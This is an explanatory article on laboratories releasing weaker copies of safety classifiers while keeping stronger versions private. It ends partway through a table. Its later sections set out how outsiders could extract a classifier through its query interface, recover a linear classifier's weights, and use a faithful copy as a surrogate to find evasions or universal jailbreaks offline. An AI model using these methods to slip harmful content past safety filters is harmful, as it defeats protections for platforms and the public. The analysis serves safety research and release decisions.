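# Publishing safety classifiers while keeping stronger versions private

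## What is a private safety classifier, and why publish a weaker copy?

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that scores text or images for violations of a content policy. News sites use them to sort reader comments, social platforms use them to find abuse, and AI laboratories run them alongside their large language models to catch dangerous requests and answers. The laboratories tend to keep their strongest classifiers private because anyone who can study a classifier freely can search for inputs it misses. But many people outside the laboratories also want a good classifier. One compromise is to train a weaker model on the private classifier's outputs and publish only that model. How safe this is depends on how much the published model reveals about the private one.

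### From score to action

Suppose a reader of a newspaper's website types the comment "Only an idiot could have written this." The site runs Talk, a commenting program from the Coral Project. Talk sends the comment to Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which returns a number between 0 and 1, say 0.86. The default threshold (the score above which a classifier flags an input) is 0.8, according to the *Toxic Comments* page of Talk's documentation, so Talk warns the reader that her comment may be toxic and lets her change it. If the new version scores 0.35, it appears at once. If it still scores above 0.8, Talk holds it for a human moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

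A classifier gives each input x a score f(x) and flags x when f(x) is greater than a threshold t. The decision boundary, which separates flagged inputs from those that pass, lies where f(x) = t. An operator can move the boundary by changing t, without retraining the classifier, so someone who knows the scores must also know t to locate the boundary.

Other operators respond to flags differently. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes escalating responses for its language model GPT-5. A customer organisation whose requests repeatedly fall in the high-risk range gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access. Anthropic's model Fable 5 passes the flagged request to a less capable model, which answers instead.

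Classifiers make two kinds of error. They produce a false positive when they flag something the policy allows, and a false negative when they pass something the policy forbids. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, recall a famous false positive from 1996, when residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for AOL because a profanity filter caught four letters in the town's name. False positives are still common at scale. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook, the share of actions that were correct, at about 91%, so roughly one action in eleven was a mistake.

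Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. An operator in effect chooses the threshold t that minimizes a·FP(t) + b·FN(t), where FP(t) and FN(t) count the false positives and false negatives at that threshold, and a and b reflect how serious one error of each kind is. This works only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that reasons in words before its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. Production guards have to keep false positives rare, and at a false-positive rate of 1%, this one kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful inputs that it catches.

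Large operators often chain several classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that uses little compute, reads the language model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a slower model, Safety Reasoner, then reviews. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. "The private classifier" can therefore mean a whole pipeline, and a published copy might imitate one stage of it.

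### Teacher and student

Developers usually train a classifier on thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe. As OpenAI explains, a traditional classifier is not given the written policy and learns it indirectly from what the unsafe examples have in common. Newer policy-following classifiers take the policy as part of their input. The examples can also be synthetic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes using a language model to generate them from a list of written rules, which allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

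A laboratory that already has a strong classifier can use it as another source of labels. It can run a large amount of text through the private model, the teacher, and train a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs. This is called distillation, a term from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The student may copy hard labels, which are the teacher's verdicts, or soft labels, which are its full probabilities. In the parking-fee example, the hard label is "flag" and the soft label is 0.86. A comment that scores 0.81 and one that scores 0.99 get the same hard label, and only the soft label shows that the first almost passed. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) similarly notes that when a teacher gives several image classes a high probability, the image probably lies near a boundary between them.

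Soft labels can carry a lot of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the ordinary labels alone, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. It misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because it had learned to rate 3 as very unlikely. After the researchers corrected the single bias term responsible, it misread only 14. It had never seen a 3, but the large network's soft labels gave small probabilities of 3 to other digits, and from these it learned which of them looked a little like a 3.

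The digit experiment gives reason to doubt that a laboratory could protect its most sensitive category just by leaving it out of the student's training text, at least where the student learns from a separate soft score for each category of harm. The experiment can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in a safety classifier, because the inputs vary far more than handwritten digits and, if the classifier returns a single score, the student has far fewer outputs to learn from.

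### Weights and interfaces

A provider can let outsiders use a classifier in two ways. The first is through an interface, or API, where users send in text and receive a score while the model stays on the provider's machines. OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint like this for text and images, and suggests that developers use the results to filter content, send it for review or act against accounts. The second is to release the model with open weights, which means publishing its parameters so that anyone can download, run and inspect them.

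A provider that offers a model only through an interface can limit queries, refuse customers and replace the model at short notice. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such releases as irreversible. Weights also permit much closer study. Auditors with access to a model's inner workings can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it (Casper, Bucknall, Chan et al., 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*), and so can attackers who download the weights.

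### Who wants a released version

Small platforms have the clearest need for published classifiers. In *CDT Celebrates the Launch of the Open Source Tooling Initiative ROOST*, Givens, Ruane and Bhatia point out that safety tools cost money and require expertise that small, non-profit and decentralised platforms often lack. (ROOST is a non-profit that distributes free safety tools.) Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* describes a company that had to build its safety tools from scratch because the same tools, already built by Snap, Reddit and others, were proprietary. A platform without a downloadable classifier can build its own, go without one, or send its users' messages to another company's interface for as long as that company keeps it running.

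Developers who build on open-weight language models are in a similar position. A laboratory that serves its model through an interface can screen every input and output, but a developer who downloads a model has to supply that screening. Training a dedicated classifier takes thousands of labelled examples for each type of harm, and examples of the worst harms are hard to get and risky to keep.

The case of researchers is the best documented, thanks to Jigsaw's Perspective API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update, and the results people relied on changed. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic.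 The ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark also changed. Outsiders could measure biases that they couldn't explain. For example, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The service ends on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help with migration.

A downloadable student would solve some of these problems, because its scores would stay the same from year to year and nobody could switch it off. It would be less useful to an auditor studying the private teacher, since a bias in the student might come from the teacher or from the student's own training. Hartmann and colleagues ask for training data and annotation schemes as well as weights, but a laboratory protecting a classifier probably won't release all of these. An auditor using the student as a stand-in for the teacher also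 needs the two to behave alike, but so does an attacker, and no choice of licence removes that conflict.

### Three kinds of leak

A student can reveal where its teacher's decision boundary lies. The usual measure of how closely the two match is fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is right. With a faithful copy, an attacker can work out offline what the teacher will allow, without anyone at the laboratory seeing the attempts.

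An attacker can also use the student to find evasions that the teacher misses. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it, and transferability is the tendency of adversarial examples made on one model to fool another. The attacker can use the student as a surrogate, a stand-in for a model they can't access, and then try the inputs that fool it on the teacher. The relevant measure is the share of inputs fooling the student that also fool the teacher.

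Lastly, the student may expose the teacher's training data, which can include users' messages or a lab's collection of known attacks. The basic test for this is membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data.

These leaks can vary independently. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists membership inference and model extraction (building a copy of a model from its answers to queries) separately in its taxonomy of attacks. A student trained on the teacher's verdicts on public web text might match the boundary closely without having seen any private examples. One trained directly on a few of the teacher's private examples might memorise some of them and still be a poor copy. Evasions can also vary independently of fidelity, because fidelity is an average over ordinary inputs and evasions are rare, strange ones. Two classifiers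 could agree on 99 comments in 100 and fail on quite different altered inputs, while a crude student that often disagrees with its teacher might share its one serious blind spot.

Errors can pass from teacher to student. Researchers have used Perspective's scores as training labels for other models, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that those models inherit its biases and then do well on benchmarks that Perspective also labelled. They base this on a survey of the literature and did not measure how much of any student's error came from its teacher.

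### What counts as a leak

An attacker is not helpless before the release. If the private classifier guards a public product, they can send it queries and watch what it blocks, and they can practise on safety classifiers that other organisations have published. The leak that matters is what the release adds to this. If A(B) is the attacker's rate of success with those existing means, and A(B + S) the rate once they also hold the student, then

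added leakage = A(B + S) − A(B),

with the same time, money and number of queries on both sides. Suppose an attacker gets 6 attempts in 100 past the teacher beforehand and 9 in 100 with the student in hand. The added leakage is 3 points. A test that reported only the 9 would blame the student for weaknesses that were already within reach. The same subtraction works for the boundary and the training data, with a different measure of success for each.

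The idea of marginal risk comes from debates over open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

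How much a student leaks therefore depends on how much access outsiders already have to the classifier it was distilled from. The student may add little if millions of customers can already probe that classifier, but the same file could add a lot if no outsider has ever queried the classifier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small increases in marginal risk add up, and this standard has the same weakness. Each published student becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a laboratory that measures only what its latest release adds could leak a lot over time without ever recording a large leak. Keeping the original baseline and also measuring each release against it would reveal the total.

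### Comments and catastrophes

How much added leakage a laboratory can accept depends on what the teacher protects. On a forum, a false negative is an insult that stays up until a reader reports it and a moderator deletes it. In that case a and b are of roughly the same order, so a student that made evasion somewhat easier would probably still be worth publishing. The biases it inherits may well do more harm than the evasions it reveals.

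For biological weapons, b is much larger than a. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries because misuse could be catastrophic, even though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Nobody can take back dangerous instructions once the model has given them. Evasions are also reusable. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work across many queries, and a student's owner can search for one without triggering any alarms. A low error rate on ordinary traffic offers little reassurance against such an attacker, who needs only one method that works.

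Anthropic surrounds the harmful and dual-use material with a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. An attacker who learned the launch version's boundary would have learned mostly where the harmless requests began. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier to draw this boundary more precisely, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The narrower margin helps users, but it also puts the boundary closer to the harmful and dual-use material, so a student model that copied the newer boundary would plausibly give an attacker more information than a copy of the old one.

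## What have laboratories released, and what have they kept back?

OpenAI, Mistral AI, Musubi and Zentropi have all released safety classifiers since late 2025. None announced its release as a distilled copy of a stronger private classifier. Some publish weights, and some offer an interface, either to anyone or only to organisations they have approved. Anthropic has promised to share with other laboratories its approach to building a classifier for nuclear weapons queries, but has not said that it will share the classifier itself.

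### OpenAI's public and private classifiers

OpenAI comes closest to having a published classifier with a private counterpart. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a policy and a text, reason in words, and classify the text under that policy. OpenAI describes them as an open-weight implementation of the approach it developed for Safety Reasoner, a private tool.

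The company tested both, along with its general reasoning model gpt-5-thinking and the gpt-oss models from which it made gpt-oss-safeguard. The results appear in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025):

| Model | Internal test, multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (private) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
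| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores on the internal test look low because the test is strict. Each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label for every policy. Suppose there were ten policies and a model's errors on them were independent. A model that was right about each policy with probability p would be right about all ten with probability p¹⁰. Safety Reasoner's 52.2% would then correspond to p = 93.7%, and the larger public model's 46.3% to p = 92.6%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, and the errors are probably not independent, but a difference of about one percentage point in accuracy on each policy could produce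 the whole 5.9-point gap.

The extra training made a bigger difference, raising the larger model from 32.5% to 46.3%. That gain is 70% of the gap between the original gpt-oss model and Safety Reasoner.

The models have nearly equal F1 scores on the two public benchmarks. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so a classifier needs both to be high to score well. OpenAI says the difference between gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner on the 2022 set is not statistically significant. It evaluated the models on that set using its internal safety policies, one of them adapted to reflect later changes. An outsider who downloads the weights has to write a policy and may not get the same score.

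Two models can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many inputs. On the internal test, the larger public model classified 46.3% of inputs correctly and Safety Reasoner classified 52.2% correctly. Because these add up to less than 100%, the two models could in principle have been right about entirely different inputs, or about almost all the same ones. OpenAI did not report how often they agreed, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the public model's judgments match Safety Reasoner's.

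It's also unclear whether OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard on Safety Reasoner's outputs. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts. It made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training the gpt-oss models to label content under a policy, but doesn't say in the announcement or the technical report that it used Safety Reasoner's outputs to do so. If it used the same experts' labels for both, the models could share mistakes even if neither had learned from the other.

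OpenAI kept Safety Reasoner private, along with the small classifiers that select content for it to review. The published models handle only text, while Safety Reasoner also checks the output of OpenAI's image generator and its video model Sora 2. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard no additional training data on biology or cybersecurity, so it concluded that its earlier worst-case risk estimates for gpt-oss still applied. These omissions may matter more than the 5.9 points. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for complex risks.

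### Other downloadable classifiers

Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are established families of open-weight guard models that use set categories of harm. Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" verdict between safe and unsafe, so each operator can decide whether to block content that receives it.

Classifiers with fixed categories are less suited to platforms that have their own rules. *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, Zentropi's documentation for a classifier that reads the user's policy, compares models on seven kinds of content. Two fixed-category models, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma, had average F1 scores of 0.52 and 0.58, compared with 0.75 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and 0.82 for Zentropi's model. The test probably favours Zentropi, which drew both the training and the test examples from its internal dataset. The fixed-category models also had to apply policies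 they were not built to follow, so their low scores do not mean they do badly on their own categories.

Newer releases mostly follow a policy that the user supplies. Mistral AI published Shieldstral in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters, handles text and images, and runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to *Introducing Shieldstral*. The user writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1. Musubi, a moderation-tools company, released the 1.7-billion-parameter PolicyLM in October. Ponak and colleagues say it scores several categories in one pass and is fast enough for live chat, while models that reason in words would take seconds per check.

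Zentropi released CoPE-B-S1 with open weights in November 2026 and offered two trillion free tokens of hosted use for those without suitable hardware. *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (Zentropi, 2026) reports that the model scored 0.766 on the company's own test of how well a model follows the policy it is given, compared with 0.777 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.045 for Llama Guard 4.

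Developers used other models to help label the training data for some of these classifiers. The technical report *Shieldstral* (2026) describes 54.1 million training examples, most of them from public datasets. Many labels in those datasets were wrong, so the developers also classified the examples with an open-source language model and removed any where its label differed from the original. The remaining labels all matched the language model's, which makes the method close to distillation from hard labels. The developers also used a language model to write 4.4 million of the examples. Because the model that checked the labels is open-source, training a classifier to match its labels doesn't expose anyone's private classifier.

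Zentropi, too, used a language model to help relabel the data for CoPE-B-A4B-MM in four passes, but does not name the model. Neither Zentropi's announcement of CoPE-B-S1 nor Ponak and colleagues' introduction to PolicyLM describes where the training labels came from. These omissions make it hard for outsiders to work out whose errors a published classifier might have inherited.

Zentropi also keeps one version of its model restricted, though apparently for commercial reasons. Anyone can download the text-only model, CoPE-B-A4B. The version that also reads images and video, CoPE-B-A4B-MM, is only for subscribers, who can run it on their own machines under a contract. The two perform almost equally on text, with average F1 scores of 0.81 for the public version and 0.82 for the subscribers' version. The subscribers' version has higher precision (0.83 against 0.74) but lower recall (0.84 against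 0.90). Zentropi mainly holds back the ability to read images and video, so the public model may be nearly as informative as the restricted one to an attacker who cares only about text.

### Publishing the engine but not the policy

A laboratory can also publish a policy-following classifier, which applies whatever rules it is given, and keep its own rules private.

If a video game forum's policy is "flag posts that discuss cheating", the classifier would flag a player's question about how to report a cheat. If the moderators change the policy to "flag posts that offer cheats", the decision boundary should move so that the same model lets the question through.

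*SingGuard* (2026), a paper about another policy-following classifier, defines the task as a function

f_θ(x, P) → (y, z, c).

Here x is the content, P is a list of rules and θ is the model's weights. The outputs are a verdict y (safe or unsafe), an optional explanation z and the rule c that the content broke. A conventional classifier has no P because training builds the policy into θ, so anyone who downloads the classifier also gets its policy.

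Many policy-following classifiers also return a score, which adds a second private setting. Shieldstral calculates its score from the values z_yes and z_no that the model gives to the two possible answers:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If z_yes is larger than z_no by 1, the score is 0.73. Shieldstral would flag the input at its default threshold of 0.5, but an operator who set the threshold to 0.8 would pass it. If a laboratory uses a private policy P* and a private threshold t*, its boundary is where s(x, P*) = t*, and someone who has only the weights doesn't know P* or t*.

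A classifier that is given a policy has to apply that policy rather than a fixed notion of harm. Zentropi trained its classifier on identical texts with opposite labels under different policies, so that it could not get them right by memorising which texts were bad. Shieldstral's developers paired each unsafe text with two questions, one about the harm it contained and one about a similar harm it didn't contain. They also wrote test pairs in which the question stayed the same and the text changed. For one pair, a language model rewrote a harmless question about controlling gravity with the mind, once to describe physical violence and once to describe a kidnapping. Only the first version should get a "yes" when the policy is about physical harm. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3% on this kind of test.

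How much protection a laboratory gets from keeping its policy private depends first on whether it runs the model it published. If it does, outsiders have the same model and can look for mistakes that it makes under any policy. Some of these mistakes may come from weakness in particular languages. On a set of translated exam questions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. The questions tested general knowledge, not moderation, but a model that understands Yoruba poorly will probably also miss some threats in Yoruba, and rewording the policy is unlikely to fix that. Anyone could find this kind of weakness by testing the model with a policy they wrote themselves.

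Outsiders can also guess part of the policy from a company's published usage rules and from what its product refuses. Someone with the same model could run it with the guessed policy and compare its decisions with those they had observed. Without the model, they would find it harder to tell whether a mismatch came from a wrong guess or from a quirk of the model.

The classifier could reveal the policy directly by repeating it. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its gpt-oss-safeguard models disclose their system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and could include a private policy. The larger model did not disclose it in 99.3% of tests, and the smaller one in 86.7%. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, which is not the models' intended use. An operator that shows users only the verdict, and not the model's reasoning, makes this kind of leak much less likely.

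The model's reasoning is unreliable evidence about OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that reflects neither the company's standard policies nor the policy the model was supposed to apply.

Some weaknesses stay hidden when a laboratory releases a classifier's weights but keeps its policy private. *SingGuard* notes that a policy-following classifier may label a risk as safe if the active policy does not cover it. Such an omission is in the policy rather than the classifier, so nobody can find it by studying the weights alone.

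The private policy is also easier to replace than the released weights. OpenAI can update the policy that Safety Reasoner applies in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier. It often launches a model with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks, so a policy that an outsider worked out at launch may soon be out of date. A mistake in the weights takes longer to fix because it requires retraining, and anyone who downloaded the old weights can keep studying them.

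OpenAI has an extra layer of protection because Safety Reasoner is a different model from the public gpt-oss-safeguard. How useful the public model is to an attacker depends on whether the two models misclassify the same inputs. The published accuracy scores do not measure this.

### Interfaces open to everyone

OpenAI released the current model behind its free moderation endpoint in September 2024 and based it on the language model GPT-4o, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). For each input, the endpoint returns an overall flag, plus a verdict and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Someone could train a student model on those scores as soft labels, even in categories that the endpoint did not flag.

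The categories in OpenAI's moderation endpoint cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none is specific to biological weapons. OpenAI uses models like those behind the endpoint as a first filter for biology, so it seems to offer the public a model related to one of its private classifiers, without the most sensitive category. As with gpt-oss-safeguard, the company has not said how similar the public and private models are.

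OpenAI plans to upgrade the model continuously and warns developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on particular scores. Each upgrade also makes an attacker's knowledge of what the old version flagged less useful.

### Interfaces for approved organisations

In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), one of the measures in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The tool is free, but only for organisations that apply and are approved.

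Platforms find known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of images investigators have already identified. New images have no fingerprint on file, so platforms need a classifier to estimate whether they show abuse. OpenAI developed its classifier with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that receives reports of such material. The partnership let OpenAI train and test the model on access-controlled data from past cases.

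Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. The share of flags that are correct would therefore rise by a factor of about 1.9 (100/52), and reviewers would see far fewer innocent images for each abusive one.

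Early users had varied results. Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI image and video models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different things, since a company may have reasons not to ban someone even when a flag is correct. Precision also depends on the mix of images people upload, because a classifier with the same error rates will produce a larger share of false alarms on a platform where abuse is rarer.

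To be approved, an organisation must be able to review the flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) attributes this requirement to the sensitivity of the material, and says other free tools for detecting new abuse images have the same one. ROOST connected the classifier to Coop, its free software for review and reporting, so that small platforms could qualify. The requirement also makes it harder to experiment with the classifier anonymously, although neither OpenAI's announcement nor ROOST's gives that as a reason.

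OpenAI estimates that this classifier is better than the tool it already had, so it seems not to have weakened the classifier for release. Restricting who may query a model can thus give a laboratory some of the protection it would otherwise get by publishing a weaker one. Restricted access does not help researchers or hobbyists who cannot get approval, and it makes every approved platform dependent on OpenAI's servers.

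OpenAI's model card (2026), which describes the classifier's training and performance, has a section called "Additional internal signals for severe subcategories". The section title suggests that the company uses finer-grained outputs for the worst material and does not offer them to other organisations. Without these outputs, an approved user would learn less about how OpenAI separates the most severe cases from the rest.

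ROOST calls the model card the first for any CSAM classifier, and it includes results by age, race and sex. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The share it missed was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as large for Black children. They consider the disclosure a step forward, because hiding such gaps does not remove them and other developers publish nothing comparable. One co-author, Camille François, is from ROOST, which was a partner in the launch, but she and her colleagues also criticize the disparity and expect OpenAI to investigate and reduce it.

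A laboratory that wants to protect a classifier reveals much less by publishing a model card than by publishing the weights. A platform can learn from the card that some groups of images need extra human review, but nobody can use the card to test a particular image in private.

Other organizations also restrict access to similar tools. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists Safer, from the non-profit Thorn, and Google's Content Safety API as options for finding new child sexual abuse material. Rodriguez and colleagues write that platforms have had to rely on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers for this task.

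### Sharing only the method

Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could not show Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. After a year of testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts that it had generated, and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. The two repeated the process to improve the classifier's precision.

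In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and had no false positives. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. Every error was therefore a missed weapons query, so the 5.2% of weapons queries it missed made up 3.8% of all prompts. This means weapons queries were about 73% of the prompts (0.038 / 0.052), and only about a quarter were harmless.

That is a small sample for concluding that false positives are rare. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless prompts would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. Anthropic did find false positives in real conversations. The classifier flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and a second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test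 prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models, so that other developers could work with the NNSA on similar safeguards. (It has also described its multi-stage classifiers in published papers.) Another laboratory that follows the approach would build a classifier from the NNSA's warning signs, without training on the outputs of Anthropic's model, so it would not copy the particular errors of Anthropic's classifier. The two classifiers might still share blind spots if both relied on the same incomplete list of warning signs.

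This channel probably reveals the least about the private model, but it helps the fewest people. A large laboratory can hire a policy team and negotiate with a government agency, while a small platform needs a classifier that already works.

The table lists the main releases by channel, from open weights to methods.

| Who | When | What outsiders get | What stays private | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
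| OpenAI | October 2025 | Weights of gpt-oss-safeguard | Safety Reasoner and the policies it applies | To get feedback and let developers apply their own policies; no reason given for keeping Safety Reasoner private |
| Mistral AI | August 2026 | Weights of Shieldstral | No stronger version announced | Products need different policies, and retraining for each is impractical |
| Musubi | October 2026 | PolicyLM-1.7B | No stronger version announced | To apply custom rules at the speed of live chat, according to Ponak and colleagues |
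| Zentropi | By May 2026 | Weights of the text-only CoPE-B-A4B | The image and video version, except for subscribers | Commercial licence |
| Zentropi | November 2026 | Weights of CoPE-B-S1 and free hosted use | No stronger version announced | To narrow the gap between what safety classification costs and what it is worth |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | Public interface with scores for text and images | Weights | To help developers build more robust moderation systems |
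| OpenAI | November 2026 | CSAM image classifier, through an interface for approved organisations | Weights and, apparently, extra signals for severe material | Approval conditions reflect the sensitivity of the material, according to ROOST |
| Anthropic | 2025 | A promised account of how it built its nuclear classifier, for other AI companies | No plan announced to release the classifier; the NNSA's classified information | To let other companies build similar safeguards |

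## How much can outsiders learn by querying a classifier that stays private?

A laboratory that publishes nothing can still reveal information about its classifier. Anyone who can send inputs to the classifier and see its outputs can train a copy on them, which is the simplest form of model extraction. The procedure is the same as distillation, except that the outsider has to pay for queries and can use only what the interface returns. The baseline A(B) for judging a published student includes what an outsider can learn this way.

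Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation endpoint return numerical scores, while Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety gives severity levels, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's endpoint does not expose the threshold that turns its scores into flags. An outsider could still estimate the threshold by comparing the lowest score that was flagged with the highest that was not. A classifier inside a chat product reveals less, because the user sees a refusal or an answer from a different model and often can't tell whether the classifier caused it.

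### Accurate copies and faithful copies

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate two things that an outsider might want from a copy. If O(x) is the original's verdict on an input x, C(x) is the copy's verdict and y is the right answer, then

accuracy = Pr[C(x) = y], and fidelity = Pr[C(x) = O(x)].

Suppose the original classifier mislabels 10 comments in 100. A copy that labeled all 100 correctly would have 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, and outsiders couldn't tell from it which ten comments the original got wrong. A copy that made the same ten mistakes would have 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity.

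Someone who wants a free moderation tool would prefer an accurate copy, while someone who wants to get forbidden content past the original needs a faithful copy that reproduces the mistakes they are looking for instead of correcting them. Jagielski and colleagues call these motives theft and reconnaissance. They also point out that someone planning evasions would care more about fidelity on altered inputs than on ordinary ones.

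### A linear classifier

The arithmetic of extraction is easiest to follow for a logistic classifier. Suppose that a language model turns each text into a list x of 768 numbers, and that the classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant β and converts the total into a score:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))).

There are 769 unknowns, the 768 weights in w and the constant β. If the interface returns exact scores, an outsider can reverse the last step:

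ln(f(x) / (1 − f(x))) = w·x + β.

A score of 0.86, for example, means that w·x + β = 1.82. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and 769 independent equations determine all 769 unknowns. The number of queries needed does not depend on the number of training examples.

An interface that returns only verdicts makes this harder. The outsider has to find points on the decision boundary, where w·x + β = 0 if the threshold is 0.5. (A different threshold only shifts β.) Multiplying w and β by the same positive number changes no verdict, so only 768 unknowns matter, and 768 boundary points in general position are enough to fix them. To find each point, the outsider takes an input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, tests the point halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the verdict changes. Each query halves the remaining distance, so twenty queries cut it by a factor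 of 2²⁰, or about a million. Finding all 768 points therefore takes about 768 × 20 = 15,360 queries.

Copying the classifier took 20 times as many queries with the scores hidden, but 15,360 queries is still not many. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, they would have cost $1.54.

Both counts assume that the outsider can choose the 768 numbers freely, but with text they can choose only the words. If the language model that produces the numbers is public, they can compute the numbers for any text and still write down 769 equations from exact scores. Finding boundary points is harder, because text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. If the language model is private too, the problem is no longer linear.

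### The first extraction experiments

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried equation-solving on commercial services. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and at BigML, a machine-learning company, then copied them through the ordinary query interfaces. Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost 7 cents, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. On BigML, they reproduced a decision tree for credit risk exactly with 1,150 queries. They listed evading spam filters and malware detectors as one motive for such attacks.

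They also measured how much harder copying became without scores. The table combines some of their results with those of Jagielski and colleagues, who directly recovered the weights of somewhat larger networks.

| Original | What the interface returned | Queries | Agreement on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
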